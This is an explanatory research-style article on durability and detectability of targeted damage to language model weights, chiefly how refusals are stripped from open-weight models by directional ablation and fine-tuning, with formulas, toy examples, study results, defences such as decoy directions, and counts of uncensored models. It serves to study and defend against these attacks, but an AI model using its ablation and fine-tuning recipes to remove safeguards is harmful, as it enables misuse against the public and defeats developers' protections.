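# Durability and detectability of targeted damage to language model weights

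## What is targeted damage to a model's weights, and what does it mean for it to last or to be found?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Almost everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model continues text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and some standard code can run the model. Targeted damage is a change to the weights that removes one thing, such as the model's refusals of dangerous requests or its knowledge of virology, while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

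Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. Text goes in as one vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Each layer multiplies that vector by the layer's weights in various ways and adds the result back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the temporary numbers computed along the way are called activations. Activations change with every prompt and disappear when the answer is finished, while the weights stay the same.

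Comparing a model's file with the original reveals a weight edit but not an activation edit. For example, a toy layer might have just two weights, 2 and 3, which multiply the two entries of its input, so that (1, 1) comes out as (2, 3). Overwriting the 3 with a 0 is a weight edit, and the output becomes (2, 0) for everyone who copies the file. Adding a line of code that zeroes the second entry while the model runs is an activation edit. The output is again (2, 0), but the file on disk is unchanged, and deleting the line restores the model's original behavior.

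Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of words, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it behaves. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices in a rank-8 correction have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. This reduction is a large part of why hobbyists can afford to retrain models.

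They also need the weights. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A company that keeps its weights private can put filters around the model, monitor how customers use it and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can easily turn off the filters, and that nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining safeguards have to be in the weights, which users can also change.

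### Who does the damage, and what is lost

The case with the most public examples is a user removing the refusals from a downloaded model. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance does this, and directional ablation (which hobbyists call "abliteration") often does too. Directional ablation removes the refusal direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The dangerous knowledge was already in the model, and the user has removed only the model's tendency to withhold it.

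Unlearning is training or editing a finished model to try to remove particular knowledge or a skill, such as hazardous biology. A developer may deliberately damage a model this way before releasing its weights publicly.

Suppliers are relevant because, as Casper and colleagues describe, open models pass through long chains of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, in which a single actor can introduce harmful behaviour. The standard example is a backdoor, in which the model behaves well until a particular input triggers the harmful behaviour. Strictly speaking, the supplier has added something, but the buyer loses good behaviour in the cases that nobody thought to test.

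A hardware fault, or an attacker who can alter stored bits, can also break a model by changing a few weights. The model may then lose a skill or stop producing sensible text.

Only the developer's unlearning is damage that the public should want to last. If a user can bring the hazardous knowledge back in an afternoon, the developer has achieved little. Everywhere else durability is bad news: refusals that stay lost after someone tries to retrain them, a backdoor that outlives the buyer's own fine-tuning, a fault that later training doesn't repair. (The word fits stripped refusals a little awkwardly, since the person who stripped them has no wish to put them back. The question becomes practical when, say, a company builds a product on a model of uncertain history and tries to make it safe again.)

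### Lasting, for how long and against what

Durability is how much of an effect remains after a given kind and amount of later change to the model. Both the kind and the amount must be specified. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make them onerous to remove. On that view, no safeguard is durable without qualification, and it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to remove one.

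Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose a model scores 70% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, and unlearning brings it down to 30%, close to the 25% that guessing would earn. An adversary who fine-tunes on 100 examples gets it back up to 40%. With 5,000 examples it reaches 68%. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores before unlearning, after it, and after the adversary's work, the share of the effect that remains is

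$$\frac{s_0 - s_2}{s_0 - s_1}$$

which is 30/40, or 75%, at the small budget and 2/40, or 5%, at the large one. It is the same unlearning both times.

A budget includes the number of examples, the computing time, the type of data, and the number of different attempts an adversary may make before keeping the best. The later change does not have to be hostile. Someone who fine-tunes a model on recipes, or rounds its weights so that it fits on a laptop, is also testing how durable an earlier edit was, probably without knowing about the edit.

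The same caution applies to claims that a model resists having its refusals removed. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) ran several removal methods on ten open-weight models, with a fixed number of search attempts per method and a cap on how far the edited model could drift from the original. On one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the best edited model still refused 14.0% of 972 harmful prompts, while a version that a hobbyist had already published refused only 1.4%. Young therefore treats 14.0% as an upper bound on the refusal that would remain after a determined effort to remove it. When Young repeated the search on two small models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2, so a single run is weak evidence that a model resists removal.

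### Finding it

A detector gives each model a suspicion score, and the auditor flags every model above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of altered models that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered models that are flagged. To interpret a flag, the auditor needs both rates and a rough idea of how common altered models are. Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 are altered, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The auditor would flag 9 of the altered models and about 50 of the 990 unaltered ones, so roughly five in six flags would be false.

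Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three altered models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unaltered ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The altered model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector with a high AUROC can still have an unacceptable false-alarm rate. To catch all three altered models here, an auditor must set the threshold below 0.4, which also flags at least one of the three unaltered models, the one that scored 0.6.

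How hard it is to find damage depends on whether the auditor has a reference model, the trusted original. With one, the auditor can compare checksums (short fingerprints of files) to see at once whether anything differs. Checksums don't show whether the difference is harmful, and harmless fine-tuning changes weights too. Without a reference, the auditor has only the suspect model's behaviour and internal activations, and must know what is normal for them. In both cases, a detector's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which models counted as "unaltered". A detector that was never tested on harmlessly fine-tuned models may seem much more accurate than it is.

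The results of a test depend just as much on which altered models it includes. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tests a detector on 14 model configurations, two of them abliterated. Both supposedly came from the same technique, but they were made by mechanically different procedures that left different traces in the activations. With two such models, the measured true-positive rate for abliteration can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

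### Counting refusals

When a model's safeguards have been stripped, the usual measure of damage is the share of harmful requests it still refuses. Measuring this requires a careful definition of refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test built on 440 unsafe requests, counts a response as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even if apologies or ethical reminders come first. It counts anything else as a refusal, including "Sure, here is my response" with nothing useful after it.

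The cheapest scorer ignores all that and searches the response for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Better scorers are language models themselves. WildGuard is a general safety classifier that, among other things, labels responses as refusals, and some research groups fine-tune a judge of their own on human labels. To check a scorer against people, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

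$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters call half the responses refusals and agree on 80% of all responses, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If both call 90% of the responses refusals, the agreement expected by chance is 82%, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

On 4,400 hand-labelled responses, Xie and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for small models fine-tuned as judges. Young quotes these figures as a guide to how far to trust each kind of scorer, but they vary between studies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.80 for phrase matching and 0.93 for WildGuard against a human consensus, on responses to a different prompt set, XSTest. *A Blind Spot in Alignment*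 (2026) reports 0.54 for keyword matching on 200 responses from 32 models. Keyword matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals in that sample, mostly because the models had refused indirectly.

Part of the spread probably comes from how hard the responses are to classify. Half of the human labels in *SORRY-Bench* are for responses to requests that the researchers had translated, enciphered or reworded to be more persuasive. A model that only repeats such a request, or answers in gibberish, counts as refusing under the rule even though it uses none of the stock phrases.

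Refusal scorers can agree less on edited models than on the originals. Young compared keyword matching with WildGuard on the same responses and found a kappa of 0.73 for the original models but 0.40 for the edited ones in the main study. For eight abliterated models that other people had published, keyword matching over the full response gave a refusal rate of 22.9%, while WildGuard gave 6.4%. The gap seems to come mainly from safety reminders late in long answers, which keyword matching counts as refusals even though WildGuard counts the answers as compliance. WildGuard is the more plausible of the two, but this is a judgement, because nobody checked it against human labels on these edited models. A claim that a model "refuses 5% of harmful requests" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts, the scorer and how much of each answer the scorer read.

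### Willing is not the same as able

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming useful to a criminal. In Young's main study, WildGuard identified which of the edited models' responses were refusals, and a second classifier judged 75.1% of the remaining responses harmful. The other quarter were neither refusals nor, by that classifier, harmful. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

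Tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, measured both competence and willingness. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, which is a measure of competence. In a separate set of tests, which measured willingness, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Removing refusals changes a model's willingness, whereas unlearning is supposed to change its competence, and a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

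Whether most of the model's other abilities still work also has to be measured. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average change on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming was mild, ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But a variant of the edit outside those 42 lowered one model's score on a programming test by 53 points.

### How many altered models are in circulation

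Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". (Heretic is a tool that automates the removal of refusals.) Other counts differ widely. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) lists 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered 17,104 models related to "uncensorship" by searching for suggestive terms and the names of popular models.

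These counts don't show that the number is falling, because a tag, a search term and a classifier each catch different things. 10a Labs started from 17,727 candidates, and its classifier, whose accuracy nobody measured, rejected 30.3% of them as false hits. The counts also measure repositories, several of which can hold the same weights. The trend within a single method is more informative. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before Heretic appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

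Copying also keeps these models available, which is separate from durability in the sense above. Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, in formats that run on ordinary computers, and those copies remain if the original is deleted. Hugging Face sometimes intervenes. Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. However, Stokel-Walker found plenty of similar models still up in November.

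By September 2026, customers could use a model with most of its refusals removed without downloading it. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup, Abliteration, that had just launched such a version of GLM-5.3. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists prices for the hosted model and is aimed at security testers and defence contractors, among others. In October the company launched a cheaper version (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*). A spokesperson told Wright that the models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The company calls its method orthogonalization and says that it removes the mechanism of refusal from GLM-5.3 while "everything else is left alone".

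## How can one edit remove refusal, and how much does it remove?

Directional ablation works because a chat model's activations differ between requests it will refuse and harmless ones, and much of that difference points the same way whatever the request is about. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. When they erased it from the residual stream, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Adding the direction was an important test because erasing it might have stopped refusals by breaking something else that refusing depends on.

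### The direction and the projection

The refusal direction is the difference between two averages. Researchers run the model on a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, record the residual stream at one layer, and average each group. Then

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Dividing the difference between the averages by its length makes *r* a unit vector. In a toy residual stream with two entries, suppose the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r* is (0.6, 0.8).

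The component of a vector *h* along *r* is the number $r^{\top}h$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Ablation subtracts that much of *r*:

$$h' = h - r\,(r^{\top}h) = (I - r r^{\top})\,h$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If a layer's output is (2, 1), its component along *r* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*r*, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along *r* is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

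Code that does this subtraction while the model runs is an activation edit. The weight edit puts the same subtraction into the file. If *W* is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - r r^{\top})\,W$$

Suppose the toy layer got its output (2, 1) by applying *W* to the input (1, 1):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.48 \\ -0.96 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

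The edited matrix turns (1, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), exactly as the activation edit did, and no input can make it produce an output with a component along *r*. If the editor changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream this way, the refusal direction never reaches later layers. The edit requires no training. The change to each matrix, $-r r^{\top}W$, has rank one, which an auditor with the original weights can look for.

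The activation and weight versions are equivalent in theory, but can give different results in a real model. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, compared two places for the subtraction in GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. With the subtraction only at the end of each layer, the model still refused 26.5% of a set of harmful prompts. With the subtraction at every point where the model writes to the stream, which is equivalent to the weight edit, it refused 17.4% of the same prompts. This is probably because one part of a layer can read what another part has just written before the end-of-layer subtraction is applied. However, storing the weight edit makes it less effective, because GLM-5.3-Flash comes with 8-bit weights and rounding the edited weights back to 8 bits restores a little of *r*. In a separate check, the model's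 refusal rate was 3.1% with the activation version and 9.4% with the stored version.

Ablation also slightly changes how the model represents harmless requests, which may explain some of the edit's side effects. In the toy case, the average harmless request has a component of 1.4 along *r*, and the average harmful one has 6.4. Ablation sets both to 0. Some later variants correct for this by leaving the harmless average unchanged.

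### What it does to a very large model

Refusal was no harder to remove from GLM-5.3-Flash, which is much larger than the models of 70 billion parameters or fewer that supplied most of the evidence after 2024. Shi and colleagues tested the original and edited models on seven sets of harmful prompts, and a language model from another developer judged the responses. Refusal fell by 41 to 89 percentage points, depending on the set. Of the 799 prompts with a usable verdict for both models, 546 were refused only by the original and two only by the edited model.

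The lower end of the 41-to-89-point range is a little misleading. The 41-point fall was on ForbiddenQuestions, where the original model refused only 51% of prompts and the edited model refused 10%. Refusal persisted most on SimpleSafetyTests, where it fell from 100% to 48%, and StrongREJECT, where it fell from 99% to 38%.

The drop in refusal seems to come from removing *r* in particular, rather than from making such a large change to so many matrices. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing a random direction orthogonal to *r* instead. Refusal on StrongREJECT was then 98.7%, compared with 99.3% with no edit and 32.0% after removing *r*. On a second set of prompts, removing the random direction did not change refusal. They tested only one random direction, and several would have made a better control, but the difference from *r* is very large.

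The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of content. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 15% about illegal goods. On HarmBench, another prompt set, it refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime. The categories are small, with around 25 prompts each on StrongREJECT, but both sets show roughly the same pattern.

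Refusals of violent or sexual requests might use some other direction. Shi and colleagues fitted new directions to the resistant categories alone and removed from one to twelve at a time. Refusal on 73 fresh prompts fell from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%, depending on how many were removed. Removing more directions also left more replies unfinished at the length limit. Unfinished replies do not count as refusals, so some of the apparent fall at the higher numbers may not reflect compliance.

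On four tests of knowledge and mathematics, the edited model scored within one point of the original. The samples were small, so a loss of up to 3.7 points on one test remains possible. The judge sorted responses only into refusals, compliance and unfinished replies, so the results don't show how useful the harmful answers were. The group had also published the edited model, which gives it some stake in the result. Still, these limitations don't easily explain the main finding that a rank-one change, with no training, removed most of the refusals from a model more than four times the size of the largest in the 2024 study.

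### Do newer models resist it?

The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing refusal, reports that ordinary directional ablation works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If so, model developers have found a way to make refusal harder to ablate, perhaps unintentionally. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

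Young applied three or four direction-based methods to each model. The simplest was the difference of averages described above. A refined version protects the harmless average and restores the original size of the weights, and another method removes several directions at once. Each model also went through ARA (arbitrary-rank ablation), Heretic's newer method, which optimises a correction to each matrix without using a direction. Young then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that were not used to make the edits. A newer model counts as harder to strip of refusal if it still refuses more of these prompts than its predecessor after the same amount of searching.

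To cap how far an edited model could drift, Young used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original's and the edited model's probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer to a harmless prompt:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

*P* is the original model's distribution and *Q* is the edited model's. If the original model gives two possible first words probabilities of 50% each, and the edited model gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.087. Young's cap was an average divergence of 0.1 over 100 prompts.

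The table shows how much more (or less) the newer model of each pair refused, in percentage points.

| Pair, older to newer | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (mean) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B to Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 to Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
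| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

For direction-based methods, the change ranges from about −1 to +37 points, so refusal is not reliably harder to remove from a newer release. Before the edits (first column), the newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, but that difference disappeared afterward. The two OLMo models refused at about the same rate until the edits, which left a large difference between them.

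The result can depend on the method, even within a single pair. For the larger Qwen pair, the three direction-based methods gave +26.9, +10.1 and −4.7. Gemma-4-31B is a more extreme case. The simplest method failed, leaving refusal at 90.1% compared with 89.3% in the unedited model, so the model would have looked almost immune if no other method had been tried. ARA reduced refusal to 0.6%.

The result also depends on the prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code, and the rest came from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public prompts. The +4.7 in the table averages these two differences.

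Loosening or tightening the cap on divergence reversed the sign of the difference between ARA and the direction-based methods in three of the four larger pairs, although Young could check this only with keyword counts on the prompts used for the search. Repeating the search can change results as much: the small Qwen pair's change after ARA went from +14.2 to 0.0 on a second run. Young repeated the search only for that pair and had to assume that the larger models vary by a similar amount. Under that assumption, the OLMo increase after direction-based edits is the only raw change in the table that exceeds run-to-run variation under both of the ways Young modelled it.

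With the refined one-direction method, refusal was 3.6% on the older OLMo model and 65.0% on the newer one. Architecture may explain part of this gap. OLMo and Gemma models rescale each output, entry by entry, before adding it to the residual stream. If the rescaling doubles the second entry, the toy output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), which again has a component along *r* (−0.48). Young corrected for this, but the OLMo gap shrank only from 61 points to 57. The corrected variant is also the one that lowered Gemma-4-31B's score on a programming test by 53 points. The training data could also be a cause. Young cites an experiment by Labunets on a small OLMo model, in which more varied openings to the refusals spread refusal over more dimensions and weakened the edit. Nobody has measured whether this happened in Olmo-3.1-32B.

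A determined attacker can get around a model's resistance to one kind of edit. ARA left Olmo-3.1-32B with a refusal rate of 10.8%, but a version that someone else had already published had a rate of 0.7%. Measured over whole answers, the published version had drifted further from the original model than Young's best edit had, but its average score on five capability tests was within a point of the original's. The direction-based searches took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, so repeating them with other methods and settings takes an attacker little time.

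### One refusal direction, or several?

Several groups have since disputed the strong claim in the 2024 paper's title. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal occupies "concept cones", in which a few basic directions each control refusal, as does any mixture of them with positive weights. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards) can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

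Joad and colleagues studied eleven kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, a lack of ability, or a request that is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for the kinds based on safety were more similar to one another than to the rest.

A toy case shows why this could matter for the edit. Suppose that requests about violence push the activations along (1, 0), requests about fraud push them along (0, 1), and the difference of averages over a mixed set is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that direction out turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which has 80% of the original length, and (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.36), which has 60%. Whether the model then refuses depends on how later layers process what remains, which might differ between the two cases. The categories that GLM-5.3-Flash still refused after the edit look a bit like this. But if this fully explained those refusals,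 directions fitted to those categories should have removed them, and they didn't.

However, even if a model represents refusal along several directions, those directions may not control it separately. Joad and colleagues steered models by adding each of their eleven directions in turn, and each produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. They explain that the kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while smaller features shape the style of the refusal. Young cites two similar results. Wang and colleagues could steer safety refusals along one dimension, and Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama-3-8B, with smaller ones that adjusted it.

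These findings conflict less than they seem to, because adding a direction and removing one are different experiments. Adding any one of several directions may be enough to trigger a refusal, so preventing refusal may require removing all of them. In Joad and colleagues' models, the eleven directions looked interchangeable when used for steering, but several components of refusal remained after ablation.

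Young's figures give mixed evidence on whether removing more directions removes more refusal. The method that removes several directions left less refusal than the simplest one-direction method on all ten models, but the refined one-direction method left less than the several-direction method on seven of them. This is weak evidence about geometry, because the methods differ in more than the number of directions, and the several-direction method was an adaptation with a narrower search than the original. It does suggest that the care taken in removing a direction can matter as much as how many are removed. Olmo-3.1-32B was one of the three exceptions. On that model, the several-direction method left 41.7%, the refined one-direction method left 65.0%, and ARA, which makes no assumption about directions, left 10.8%.

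I would conclude only that one direction accounts for most of refusal in most of the models tested so far, and that some refusal does not depend on it. That remainder differs between models and has no agreed description.

### What else the edit changes

Directional ablation can affect more than refusal, though it is usually said to leave the rest of the model unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found little change on standard tests, apart from small drops on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mathematical ability seems more fragile. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes in scores on a test of grade-school word problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. Such problems take several steps, and a small disturbance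 early on can make the final answer wrong.

Capping first-token divergence does not prevent such losses. In the 2026 comparison of releases, this divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03). A measure of divergence over whole answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48). This makes sense because a model can start a sentence normally and still go wrong later.

As a side effect, edited models wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests, which is arguably an improvement. GLM-5.3-Flash refused 6 of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording before the edit and none after it. In the comparison of releases, such refusals fell significantly in 41 of 42 edited models.

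Capability tests can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on predicting whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each model made 5,400 predictions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five attempts at each prediction. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove, but the abliterated Gemma model still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often.

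Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when prompted to argue against their own decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market.

Fafuła registered three predictions in advance, and only the increase in optimism was confirmed. The intervals around both figures are well clear of zero. But the same person made both edited models. The study also compared each one only with its original, so it can't separate the effect of losing the refusal direction from the effect of disturbing the weights in general. A model with a random direction removed would have been a useful control. The distinction hardly matters to a company that plans to use an "uncensored" model as an agent, since the decisions change either way.

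### Defences built for this edit

If the edit works because refusal is concentrated in one direction, a developer might try to spread it out. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) did this by fine-tuning three small models on longer refusals. Ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, whereas these first give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. After ablation, the fine-tuned models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% to 20.7% for the ordinary versions.

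The edit also damaged the defended models in other ways. The share of coherent responses fell from 100% to as low as 89.1%, and two of the three models lost about five points on a test of general knowledge. This damage is arguably the purpose of the defence, because an attacker who removes the refusals is left with a worse model. It also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret, because the judge classified responses as safe or unsafe and may well have counted muddled ones as safe. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the attack removed only one direction at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well longer refusals would withstand ARA.

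Another defence is to train the model with its refusal direction removed, so that it learns to refuse by other means. Young cites two versions. One cut the success of an ablation attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and the other cut attack success by about 95%. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried a related method on Qwen3-8B, with harmless questions about film directors standing in for dangerous ones. After ablation, the defended models still refused 88.8% to 99.9% of the questions, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. When Proud and Fram fine-tuned the models instead, eight training steps, the fewest they measured, were enough to remove refusal from both the defended and undefended models.

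Another defense adds decoy directions to mislead the attacker about which direction controls refusal. Suppose that refusal runs along (1, 0), and that the developer trains the model so that harmful requests also produce a large activation along (0, 1), which has no effect on refusal. The difference of averages might now be (1, 7), which gives a unit vector of about (0.14, 0.99). Projecting that out of (1, 0) leaves (0.98, −0.14), so the attacker removes most of the decoy but very little of the refusal direction. Young reports that in a test by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, who developed the method, decoys cut the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%.

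Decoys are weaker against an attacker who doesn't rely on averages. Proud and Fram trained 12 decoy models, again on film questions with Qwen3-8B, and attacked the five that had passed their checks. Their attack optimised directions so that removing them would stop the refusals, so a decoy with no effect on refusal gave little protection. The refusal rate fell from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1% in all five models.

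This is consistent with the fall from 88.7% to 18%, which came from a different attack on a different model with harmful prompts. But it means that the 18% is the result of one attacker's method, not the most an attacker could achieve. The stripped models also answered only 0% to 46.4% of the film questions correctly, compared with 56.5% to 61.1% for undefended models. On another set of questions, though, they still picked the right director out of four at least 94% of the time. Proud and Fram designed their attack to remove refusals, not to recover the answers, so a more patient attacker might get more correct answers from these models.

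Young also describes a defence by Russinovich that leaves refusal unprotected. An attacker can remove the refusals, but most of the model's answers to hazardous requests are then deliberately false.

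## Why does a little fine-tuning undo safety training, and can refusal be restored?

Unlike directional ablation, fine-tuning can remove refusals without an editor having to find where refusal is represented in the model. Researchers were using it this way before the 2024 paper on the refusal direction. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of an OpenAI model in 2023 for less than $0.20, using ten dangerous requests paired with answers that complied. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1% with under $200 of LoRA training.

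Newer models are not clearly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that ten harmful examples can remove refusal almost entirely, and that some newer models seem more vulnerable than older ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, needed 13 examples for three of the four open-weight models they tested. The fourth, Gemma 2, resisted all four ordinary fine-tuning methods but did not resist a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

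Fine-tuning and ablation remove similar amounts of refusal. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared them on six models, and each method removed more refusal than the other on three. In ordinary chat models, ablation cut refusal by 74.4% and fine-tuning by 62.3%. In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, ablation cut it by 29.3% and fine-tuning by 45.3%, though those models had refused less to begin with.

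### Harmless data can do it too

A user can also remove a model's refusals by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
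|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

LoRA did almost no harm at 100 examples, but its protection weakened as the data grew, especially on Llama.

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama also lost 13.6 points on a test of general knowledge, so the training damaged more than its refusals. Other harmless data does much less damage. When Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ordinary tasks, unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after school mathematics, 18.5% after writing database queries and 30.9% after summarising chats. The two groups used different judges and training settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but clearly not every customer should expect a rate of 75%.

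Extra refusal training before fine-tuning did not reliably keep the model safe afterwards. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 extra examples of refusals, which reduced its unsafe answers to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra refusal training. With about 10,000 extra refusals, the rate after fine-tuning was 59.6%.

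One older explanation is that a few examples cause the damage because their training updates happen to conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The ordinary Llama model still gave unsafe answers 52.7% or 66.7% of the time, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76.2% for random examples. This suggests that conflict makes the damage worse, but that examples with little conflict also cause it.

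### Why refusal gives way so easily

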